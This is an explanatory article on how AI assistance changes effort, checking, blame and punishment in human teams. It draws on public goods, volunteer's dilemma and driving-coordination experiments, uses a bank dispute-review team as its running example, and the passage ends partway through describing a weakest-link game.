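# How AI Assistance Changes Cooperation, Blame and Norm Enforcement in Human Teams

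## What keeps a team cooperating, and where AI enters

Teams now hand parts of their shared work to artificial intelligence (AI), which can change how teammates treat each other as well as how fast they work. People who use AI, or who know that a colleague does, may put in less effort, ask a chatbot instead of a colleague, or blame a different person for a mistake. A good assistant may also leave them more time for their colleagues. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, that much of the research on people and machines has looked at one person with one system. Research on how AI affects the way people treat each other builds on an older literature about how groups manage to cooperate, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

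At a bank, for example, three reviewers might share one queue of disputed card payments. Each reviewer opens the next case, reads the file and decides whether to refund the customer. The manager sees only the team's total. The work goes well if all three read the files instead of approving refunds on sight or skipping the long ones. Some cases need knowledge that only one reviewer has, so the other two have to ask her, and she has to drop her own work to answer. When one reviewer refunds a fraudster, a colleague who notices has to say so. If one reviewer keeps leaving the hard cases to the others, somebody has to raise it and have an unpleasant conversation.

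A team depends on its members putting in effort, asking for and giving help, objecting to mistakes, and sanctioning people who shirk. Each of these burdens the person who does it, while most of the benefit goes to others.

### The public goods game

Economists study that structure with the public goods game, an experiment in which each member gains by keeping money but the group gains most if all contribute. In a common version four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides, without knowing what the others choose, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put nothing in. A player who contributes g tokens earns

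20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

If all four give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The three contributors end with 24, and the fourth, who also kept the original 20, ends with 44. Economists call this player a free rider, meaning a member who benefits from the others' contributions without making one.

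A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the others do, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Players who care only about their own money should therefore give nothing. Real players contribute substantial amounts at first, then less over time. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60% of the endowment. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

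### Why contributions slide

Much of the explanation is conditional cooperation, which means that people contribute more when they expect or see others contribute more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* by having 44 students in Zurich fill in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens. The students played once, for real money, so nobody could profit from building a good reputation. Half of them said they would give more as the others gave more. Thirteen students, about 30%, wrote zero in every row. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens, then lowered them again.

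The sample of 44 students was small, but the pattern has held up in replications. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 of them, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and again found that conditional cooperation was the main pattern. Free riding was frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did.

Most conditional cooperators also give a little less than the others do. Only four of the 22 in the Zurich study matched the others exactly. If each player gives four-fifths of what the others gave in the round before, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 8, then to 6.4, and to about 1.3 by the tenth round.

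Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this account on 140 students. The students filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds with changing partners, stating each time what they expected the others to give. The researchers classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders. They concluded that contributions would fall even in a group with no free riders, because people only partly match what others give.

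For the three reviewers, this means the team's effort can decline without anyone deciding to shirk, if each does slightly less than they think the others do. Because effort depends on beliefs about colleagues, AI can affect it by changing those beliefs, without changing the work itself. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) found that players gave less when they merely knew that others in their group might consult AI.

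### What punishment adds

In the basic game, conditional cooperators can respond to a free rider only by stopping their own contributions, which also hurts the other contributors. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with an added punishment stage. In that stage, each player saw what every other member of the group had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 9 for five and 30 for ten. Giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce that of a person who broke a norm is called costly punishment.

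In the example with one free rider, suppose each of the three contributors spends 2 tokens to buy two points. The free rider loses 60% of 44 tokens and ends with 17.6, far below the 32 he would have earned under full cooperation. But punishing free riders is itself a public good, so each contributor would rather leave the expense to the other two, and purely selfish players would never pay for it. If everybody knew that all the players were purely selfish, nobody would expect to be punished, and the extra stage would change nothing.

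It changed a great deal. Some students stayed in the same group of four throughout, while others joined a newly drawn group each round and so had almost no chance of benefiting later if a free rider started contributing more. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
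| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players assigned punishment points mainly to people who gave less than the rest of their group, and assigned more points the further below they fell. In fixed groups, a player who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average. When a fixed group punished someone for giving less than the full 20 tokens, that player gave more in the next round in 89% of cases. Anger seems to have been part of the motive. In a longer working-paper version under the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that free riding caused strong negative emotions among cooperators, and that these grew with the shortfall.

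Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money, so higher contributions did not make the groups richer straight away. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and changing groups did so only in the last two rounds.

Whether punishment leaves a group better off depends heavily on the setting. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 online participants, varying 14 features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered average group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. The effect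 on earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction across settings. In a second wave, which repeated each setting several times and so gave firmer estimates, it ranged from a 29% improvement to a 44% reduction.

Whether players could communicate was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help or hurt a group, more than three times as important as the next feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only where players could talk. The cost and severity of the punishment hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects before anyone pays to enforce it, though their design does not isolate the reason. They also asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to forecast the results, and none did better than the statistical model, so a manager's guess about whether peer pressure will help a team is probably unreliable.

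These players had no jobs at stake and did not have to keep working together afterward. At work, people punish colleagues by complaining about them, shunning them or refusing to help them, and they can do this for reasons other than raising effort. Fehr and Gächter mention workers on piece rates who punished colleagues for violating production quotas. Workers have often used such informal quotas to hold output down.

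### Speaking up, and leaving it to others

The game covers effort and sanctions well, but it is less useful for understanding a reviewer who needs to ask a question or thinks a colleague has made a mistake. Whether that reviewer speaks up depends on psychological safety, the shared belief that one can ask, admit an error or object without suffering for it. For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Amy Edmondson (1999) surveyed and observed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of it performed better. Her data are correlational, so good performance may also have made people feel safer.

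Even people who feel safe may not speak up, because they feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard a recording of what they believed was another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Those who did not report it were still concerned; many had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right.

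Social loafing is the related tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked people to clap and shout, alone and in groups. Individuals made less effort in groups, and this loss was separate from what the group lost through poor coordination. To distinguish the two, the researchers had some participants shout alone while believing that others were shouting with them. Effort fell to 82% of the solo level with one imagined partner and to 74% with five, according to Psychology Notes HQ's teaching page *Social Loafing*. FORRT's open teaching resource *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* explains that people loaf more when they think that nobody will notice their contribution or that the group does not need it.

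### Four positions for AI

At the bank, one reviewer starts pasting case files into a chatbot and reading its opinion before she decides. Here AI is one member's private tool. She still makes every decision, and her colleagues may not know about the chatbot. But she may stop asking them questions, and if they find out, they may change their minds about how hard she works.

She could go further and let an AI agent decide her share of the cases in her name. Delegation means letting an AI carry out a task or make a decision on one's behalf, rather than only asking it for advice. If the AI, now her delegate, refunds a fraudster, the team has to work out how responsible she is for the mistake.

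The bank might instead connect the AI to the queue as a fourth reviewer that takes cases and posts in the team's chat. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. A team that relies on reciprocity, the returning of favours and concessions, could therefore lose some cooperation even if the AI never refuses a request.

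Finally, the AI can monitor or judge the members. It might score each reviewer's speed and accuracy, or flag decisions that look careless. This can affect sanctions because it gives reviewers evidence about each other that they never had, and it may also spare them from having to confront a colleague. How much a score matters depends on the bank's rules as well as the score's accuracy. The same software can have two roles at once, as when an assistant drafts a reviewer's decisions and also reports her error rate to the manager.

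### When the team's job is to check the AI

Suppose the bank now lets the AI decide every dispute and has the three reviewers check its decisions. The reviewers are now a human oversight team, meaning two or more people who share the job of checking, correcting or stopping an AI system or its output. They contribute attention to the common project, which is hard for others to see. If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also right in 95. Her colleagues cannot tell her from a careful reviewer unless they recheck her work or one of the five errors is discovered.

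That weakens the supports described so far. Conditional cooperators who see a colleague clearing cases very quickly may conclude that she is skimming and start to skim too. Team members also have little evidence on which to base sanctions, whereas the students in Zurich could see exactly how many tokens each person contributed. A reviewer who spots an error may have to contradict both the machine and a colleague who has already approved its decision, which takes some psychological safety.

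Adding more people does not necessarily make it more likely that someone will help. Darley and Latané calculate the chance that at least one of n onlookers acts as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that any one of them does. Applied to their data on who acted before the victim's voice cut off, the formula gives 85% for one onlooker, 86% for two and 84% for five. The chance barely changed because each person was less likely to act when they thought others were present. If each of the five had been as likely to act as someone who thought they were alone, the chance would have been above 99.9%.

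The same arithmetic would apply to a sequential double check, in which a second checker inspects what a first checker, human or machine, has already inspected, if each took less care because of the other. A review queue differs from a seizure heard over an intercom, because the onlookers faced a sudden emergency and could not find out what the others were doing, while three reviewers in one office can ask who has read the file.

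## What theory predicts when AI takes over a task

Only one of the three reviewers at the bank has to read a disputed case for all of them to benefit. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed games with this structure, in which one volunteer can provide something for everybody at a personal sacrifice, and everybody loses if nobody volunteers. Unlike in the public goods game, a selfish player's best choice depends on what the others do, so such a player should volunteer only when they expect nobody else to. Diekmann linked the case where nobody volunteers to diffusion of responsibility.

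### Checking as a volunteer's dilemma

Suppose reading a file costs a reviewer c in effort, and each reviewer gains b if at least one person reads it, averaged over sound and faulty files. A reviewer who reads gets b − c for certain. A reviewer who skips gets b unless the other n − 1 people skip as well. If everybody skips with probability s, skipping is worth b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, reading and skipping must be worth the same, which gives

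s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

With two reviewers, c = 1 and b = 20, each skips 5% of the files. Both skip the same file 0.25% of the time, so 0.25% of errors escape.

Suppose an AI also checks every file and catches a share a of the errors. A human check now helps only with errors the AI misses, so its value falls from b to (1 − a)b. If the AI catches 90% of errors, that value is 2, and each reviewer skips half the files. Both reviewers skip the same file a quarter of the time. The AI misses 10% of errors and the humans miss a quarter of those, so 2.5% of all errors escape, ten times as many as before.

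The AI leaves the reviewers no better or worse off. Without it, each loses 0.95 per file to the effort of reading and 0.05 to escaped errors. With it, each loses 0.5 to effort and 0.5 to errors, so the total is 1 either way. Customers who suffer from the errors but do none of the reading are worse off with the AI.

A somewhat better AI makes the outcome even worse. Once the AI catches 95% of errors, a human check is no longer worth the effort, so nobody reads anything and 5% of errors escape. The pair does better with the AI than without it only if the AI catches more than 99.75% of errors.

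The same formula gives these results for other team sizes, again with an AI that catches 90%.

| People sharing the queue | Each skips, without AI | Errors that escape | Each skips, with AI | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.25% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 1.1% | 71% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 47% | 2.4% | 84% | 4.2% |

A reviewer working alone reads everything in both cases, because the benefit of a check (2) still exceeds its cost (1). Diekmann (1993) notes that the game also has equilibria in which one player volunteers and the rest stay out, though players usually cannot reach them without coordinating. A rota that gives each file one named reader would provide that coordination. The theory therefore predicts that adding an AI should reduce human checking most where people share a queue, and much less where each file has a named reader.

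All of this is an illustration. It assumes that a human who reads a file always finds the error, that the reviewers have equal stakes and behave as the equilibrium requires, and that they decide whether to read without seeing the AI's result.

The first is false, since people miss errors even when they look. Experiments on double checks have measured how much attention people lose. If readers are fallible, a second reading has some value, so each reviewer has a little more reason to do it.

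Equal stakes are also unlikely, because the reviewer whose name is on the refund usually has more to lose. When stakes differ, the equilibrium is odd because the reviewer with more to lose skips more often. Each reviewer has to skip just often enough to keep the other indifferent between reading and skipping, so if one has 40 at stake and the other 20, the first skips 5% of files and the second only 2.5%. A real team would more likely leave the reading to whoever has more to lose.

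Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But in other laboratory work people have volunteered more than the equilibrium predicts, and a higher cost of volunteering has discouraged them only in the smallest groups.

The last assumption fails when the software shows its verdict first. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. That is harmless if the AI's confidence is a good guide to which files need reading, but dangerous if the AI is often confidently wrong.

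The tenfold figure is therefore not very reliable. An increase of some size is more believable, because anything that makes one more check less valuable gives each person more reason to leave the checking to someone else.

### Paying for care when errors are rare

A rota determines who reads a file, but not how carefully they read it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a model in which people put in less effort as the AI improves, so a firm can get worse results from people and AI together when it uses a better algorithm. He then tested the model on 181 recruiters.

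Less effort can be the right choice. In a worked example in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a company's accounts takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking every draft saves time only if more than 4.5% of them contain an error. Less effort becomes a problem when the employer wants more care than the checker has reason to give. The paper tests its predictions on AI reviewers, so it gives no direct evidence about people.

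Suppose the bank pays a reviewer an amount R for each correct decision. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer catches a share e of its errors, and the effort of doing so costs her e²/2. She does best by choosing e = pR. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the bank must pay 10 per correct decision for her to catch half the errors. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, it must pay 100.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep a person checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Their proof covers random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with colleagues. They propose planting errors. If the bank corrupts the AI's output in 5% of cases and pays 10 for each planted error she corrects, she will again catch half the errors, however accurate the AI is. This works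 only if she cannot tell the planted errors from real ones.

Human oversight may cost less if the AI fails in predictable places. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, because people then know where to check for errors.

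AI that helps the reviewer directly can also weaken her incentive to be careful. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work by more than it reduces the effort needed for excellent work. Suppose that, with effort measured in the same units as pay, careful work takes a reviewer 10 and always succeeds, while quick work takes 6 and succeeds nine times in ten. She will choose careful work only if success pays at least 40, which is the difference in effort of 4 divided by the one-in-ten difference in success. If AI lowers the effort to 8 for careful work and 2 for quick work, the difference grows to 6 and success has to pay at least 60, so careful work is harder to sustain even though both kinds of work have become easier. Fahn and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support as evidence for their assumption, but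 a tool that mainly helped with the hard part of the job would have the opposite effect.

These models have one worker and one employer. In a team, a reviewer who slackens may lead colleagues who are conditional cooperators to slacken too. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a team whose members monitor each other. Replacing some of them with AI can undermine that monitoring, so the firm may have to pay the remaining workers more. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models who joins a team of academic peer reviewers. Once AI is good enough, people who would have declined to review a paper accept and let the AI do the work. The pool of reviewers grows and average effort falls, even if the conscientious reviewers work as hard as ever.

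### Passing the blame to a delegate

A reviewer who lets an AI decide her cases may also hope to escape blame for the bad decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied this motive with human delegates. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with one player A, one player B and two players C. Each group's 20 points could be split fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 for each C. A could choose the split or hand the choice to B, who could not refuse. One randomly selected C could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others. In another version, A could hand the choice to a computerised die, which everybody knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time.

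When the unfair split came about, the Cs took away these points on average.

| Who chose the unfair split | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| A, who could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A, who could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B spared A more than two-thirds of the punishment, and As delegated more often when the Cs could punish (56%) than when they could not (17%). Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning A 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When a separate set of players repeated the game for ten rounds, the Cs did not learn to see delegation as a way of avoiding punishment, and its use rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

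An AI delegate resembles B in that it appears to make a choice, and the die in that nobody can punish it. When A delegated to B, total punishment stayed about the same and most of it moved to B. When A delegated to the die, total punishment fell by about a quarter and A bore most of what remained. If colleagues see an AI as they saw the die, a reviewer who delegates to it will be punished less but will still be the main target. If they see it as they saw B, she will avoid almost all punishment, and most of the blame will go to the AI, which cannot suffer from it.

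Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, argue that delegating to AI may be especially tempting. People can set a goal, such as higher sales, without asking how the AI will reach it, and the system is often obscure enough that they can deny knowing. But an AI may be a less natural target for blame than B, who shared in the gains from the unfair split, because an AI gains nothing from a bad refund. Experiments on blame for AI decisions test this comparison directly.

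### Nobody, or the nearest person

Two well-known accounts differ on who is to blame when a machine makes the decision. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody we can fairly blame. We can fairly blame people only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for what it does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Responsibility can't be divided this way when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias adds that such a system learns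 by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable even if everyone has done their job properly.

One reply is to have a human expert check each decision and answer for it. Matthias considers this in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, and rejects it because the machine is meant for places with no expert available. That reason does not apply to a bank that employs reviewers. His point about control is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who has twenty seconds per case, or who lacks the information the AI used, has little control over the result even though she approves it.

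Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in practice people do find somebody to blame, but often the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases involves a team, the crew of Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. At one point, one pilot was pushing his stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel the other's movements through the controls. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so lowering the nose, the correct response, set the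 warning off again. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus had already started replacing that type of sensor.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been switched off.

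People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story broke. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which an operator seemed able to intervene. The article cannot show how common the pattern is, because she chose a handful of cases to explain the idea and newspaper coverage is a rough guide to whom people blame.

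Matthias writes about who deserves blame and Elish about who gets it, so both could be right. A responsibility gap may even lead people to blame the nearest operator. If an experimenter gradually reduces a reviewer's control over a decision, people who judge as Matthias thinks they should will blame her less and less, while people who judge as Elish describes will go on blaming her. Reviewers who expect to be blamed even when they have little control have a reason to avoid being the last person to approve a case, or to insist that a colleague sign it too.

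### When colleagues cannot read each other's intentions

When a reviewer approves a bad refund with an AI's help, her decision is harder to interpret than a low contribution in a public goods game. She may have skimmed the file, read it closely and found the AI's reasoning convincing, or followed an instruction to trust the tool. Fahn and colleagues argue that employers face a similar problem, because good results are weaker evidence of effort when AI makes acceptable work easy.

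Uncertainty of this kind should make people less likely to confront a colleague. Diekmann lists punishing a norm violation as an example of a volunteer's dilemma, so the earlier formula applies. Suppose two reviewers suspect the third of shirking. A reviewer who confronts her loses 1 point, and both gain 4 points if the shirking stops. If they are sure she is shirking, each stays silent 25% of the time, and both stay silent about 6% of the time. If they think there is a 50% chance she is shirking, the expected benefit falls to 2 points, each stays silent 50% of the time, and both stay silent 25% of the time. Worry about accusing an innocent colleague would make silence even more likely.

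However, people punish outcomes as well as intentions. Bartling and Fischbacher's As who left the choice to the die had the same intention however it fell, but the Cs took 2.98 points from them after an unfair result and only 0.56 after a fair one. Across the experiment, the unkindness of a player's choice explained 29% of the variation in punishment, and the outcome explained 21%. Responsibility, measured as the player's share of the rise in the chance of an unfair result, explained the most, at 42%. So AI may change who gets punished as well as how often. If colleagues cannot tell what somebody intended, they may judge by results, punishing a careful reviewer who was unlucky and sparing a careless one who was lucky.

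Records could have the opposite effect. If the software logs that a reviewer approved a forty-page file after four seconds, her colleagues know more about her effort than they did when she worked on paper.

### How AI could bring a team closer

The optimistic case begins with the time AI saves. If an AI summarises the files and looks up the rules, a reviewer has a spare hour to help a colleague with a difficult case. Helping is easier for her than it used to be, so she does it more readily, and the colleague has a favour to return. Participants in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) hoped for something like this in academic peer review. They imagined AI summarising manuscripts, checking references, giving them background on unfamiliar fields, and condensing the discussion among several reviewers into points they could respond to. These were hopes about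 future tools, so they are weak evidence of what people would do with the time.

AI output may also give colleagues more to discuss. Somebody has to decide whether the AI's reasoning is sound, and two reviewers may doubt it for different reasons. Colleagues may also find it easier to object, because criticising a draft that none of them wrote is less likely to offend anyone. Objecting becomes harder once a colleague has approved the draft.

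In the volunteer's dilemma, the outcome depends largely on whether AI makes errors easier to find or only makes them rarer. The example above assumed that AI leaves the cost of a human check unchanged. If it also points the reviewer to the relevant passage and cuts that cost from 1 to 0.1, each of the two reviewers goes back to skipping 5% of the files, and only 0.025% of errors escape, a tenth of the original rate. The pair misses fewer errors than it did without AI as long as the cost of a check is below about 0.32.

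Elish doubts that spare time leads to better judgement. She cites research on automation in which operators lost skills and became less aware of what was going on as machines took over more of the work. At the bank, the manager might also fill the spare hour with more cases, or the reviewer might ask the AI instead of her colleagues. Workplace records of the time people spend collaborating give some indication of which happens.

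### The competing predictions

| | One prediction | The rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | People check less once an AI also checks, especially in shared queues, and their colleagues follow. | People use the time they save to help each other, and easier checking means more of it. |
| Objecting | Each person leaves it to a colleague or to the AI to raise a problem. | People object more, because criticising an AI's draft offends nobody. |
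| Blame | Blame shrinks as control passes to the AI. | The nearest human gets the blame even with little control. |
| Punishment | People punish less, or go by results, because they cannot tell carelessness from misplaced trust. | People punish shirking more accurately, because the software records who did what. |

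## Cooperation games in which a partner uses AI

Two reviewers at the bank will sometimes want the same easy case. One has to let the other have it, and over a month both do well if they take turns. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested how machine assistance affects such turn-taking. Their players drove small robot cars towards each other on a single road, so somebody had to give way.

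### The driving game

The 240 players in the main experiment, all in the United States, controlled the cars over the internet and watched the road through onboard cameras. They played ten rounds in fixed pairs. In each round, a player's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until their car reached the far end of the road, reaching zero after 30 seconds. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost three-quarters of their speed while off it. If the cars crashed, neither driver earned anything for the round.

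Game theorists call this the chicken game. Let b be what a driver earns on a clear road and c the cost of swerving. Each driver then earns the following.

| | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 | b |
| You swerve | b − c | b − c |

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. A driver does best by going straight if the other swerves (10 instead of 6) and by swerving if the other goes straight (6 instead of 0). If both swerve in every round, each earns 6. If they take turns going straight, each earns 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8. To start taking turns, one of them has to swerve first without knowing whether the other will swerve in the next round.

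One group of pairs drove manually, with only a warning when the cars came close. In a second group, both cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car one time at a fixed distance but left the drivers to work out who would move aside. A third group had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment if the driver had not. A fourth had both systems. Half the pairs in each group could also send two stock messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" All drivers knew what assistance both cars had. The systems followed simple distance rules and were far cruder than a modern AI agent, though Shirado and colleagues treat them as a basic form of AI support.

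The table gives the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way, and the share that belonged to a sequence of turn-taking.

| | One driver gave way, no messages | Turn-taking, no messages | Turn-taking, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | similar to braking | 5.3% | 5.3% |

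Automatic braking helped because it slowed the cars down. To start taking turns, one driver has to pull aside early enough for the other to notice and drive on, and braking gave both drivers time to do this. Messages mattered more for the next step, when the other driver had to give way in return. Without messages, braking made people more willing to give way but did not significantly increase turn-taking.

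Automatic steering removed the threat of a head-on crash. If both drivers go straight, they now earn b − c\*, where c\* is the amount lost to the delay from the automatic swerve. With c\* at 3, that is 7 each. Going straight now earns more than swerving whatever the other driver does (10 instead of 6 if the other swerves, 7 instead of 6 if the other goes straight). Taking turns would still earn 8 on average, but the drivers sped up and relied on the automatic swerve. Even when one of them pulled aside early, the other was often going too fast to benefit. Players sent at least one message 42.3% of the time in manual driving but 15.3% of the time with automatic steering, and many of those messages came too late, after the cars had passed.

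Drivers with automatic steering earned more than players in every other condition, including the pairs who managed to take turns. Among pairs with messaging, they made about 65 cents a round, against 56 cents for manual drivers. The automatic swerve must therefore have cost so little that taking turns was no longer worth the trouble. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference as a surcharge of 14.7% that manual drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. But the drivers did not choose their cars, so nobody knows whether they would have paid it. They did seem to value a partner giving way for its own sake, since they were more satisfied with partners who had done so, regardless of their own earnings.

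If money were the whole explanation, drivers should take turns again once automatic steering costs more than swerving by hand. The condition with both automatic braking and automatic steering tested this. The cars stopped, and if the driver pressed on, they left the road at a quarter of their speed, which made taking turns the most profitable arrangement again. Without messages, drivers gave way about as often as they did with braking alone. With messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% in manual driving, and they seldom used the messages. Something besides money seems to have discouraged them from taking turns. This evidence is thin because each condition had only 15 pairs, and as few as four pairs could have produced the 24.7% (37 of 150 rounds).

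Shirado and colleagues explain the results by whether a machine supports or replaces human agency, meaning people's own part in a decision. Braking left the drivers a problem to solve together, while steering solved it for them. At the bank, software that warns two reviewers when they have opened the same file would work like braking. Software that assigns every file would work like steering. It might well get through the queue faster, but the reviewers would have fewer occasions to do each other favours, and some of their work, such as answering a colleague's question, still depends on favours.

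### What happened when the assistance stopped

In a supplementary experiment, the researchers had another 60 people play in 30 pairs, all with messaging, and switched the automatic steering on or off after the fifth round. When they switched it on, drivers adapted quickly, giving way less, driving faster and sending fewer messages. When they switched it off, drivers hardly changed their behavior. These drivers had to avoid crashes themselves again and had as much to gain from taking turns as any manual pair, but they did not give way significantly more often than expected had the steering stayed on.

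Shirado and colleagues conclude that reciprocity may take time and effort to recover. With 15 pairs and five remaining rounds, the experiment could easily have missed a slow recovery, and it cannot show how long the effect would last. If an oversight team used a tool that automatically reassigned unopened files, its reviewers might have no habit of covering for each other when the tool failed.

In a follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), 120 pairs played the same game, half with robot cars and half with virtual cars in a simulated landscape. Half of each group had automatic steering. None of the 60 pairs with automatic steering took turns, with or without messages. Pairs without it took turns in 4.7% to 24.7% of rounds, most often when they drove robot cars and could send messages. Automatic steering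 again raised earnings.

The players' comments afterwards fit the idea that they had stopped seeing a shared problem. One driver with automatic steering wrote of aiming for the largest possible bonus and added, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". A driver without it wrote, "We took turns staying on the road." The researchers picked out these few comments, which illustrate the two attitudes but don't show how common each was.

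### Knowing that others may use AI

Both drivers in a pair had the same assistance and knew it, but office workers often have to guess whether a colleague uses AI, and what for. Atella-Suri and Kube studied the effect of this uncertainty in April 2026 with 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool. Their main comparison involved 161 people who were barred from using AI. They told 81 of them that everyone else in the group had received the same message, and the other 80 that the ban didn't cover every member, so some might use AI to decide.

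Everyone played the public goods game once, in the 20-token version described earlier. Those who thought that others might use AI contributed 7.39 tokens on average, about 22% less than the 9.53 tokens in the other group. The paper gives 29% because it divides by the lower figure. Contributions varied widely within each group, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

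They then played a second game, the weakest-link game, which is a fair model of work that is only as good as its worst part. Each of the four players has 20 hours and decides how many to put into a joint project. Each player receives 1.6 times the smallest contribution in the group, plus whatever hours they held back. If all four put in 20 hours, each gets 32. If three put in 20 and the fourth puts in nothing, the three get nothing and the fourth keeps 20.

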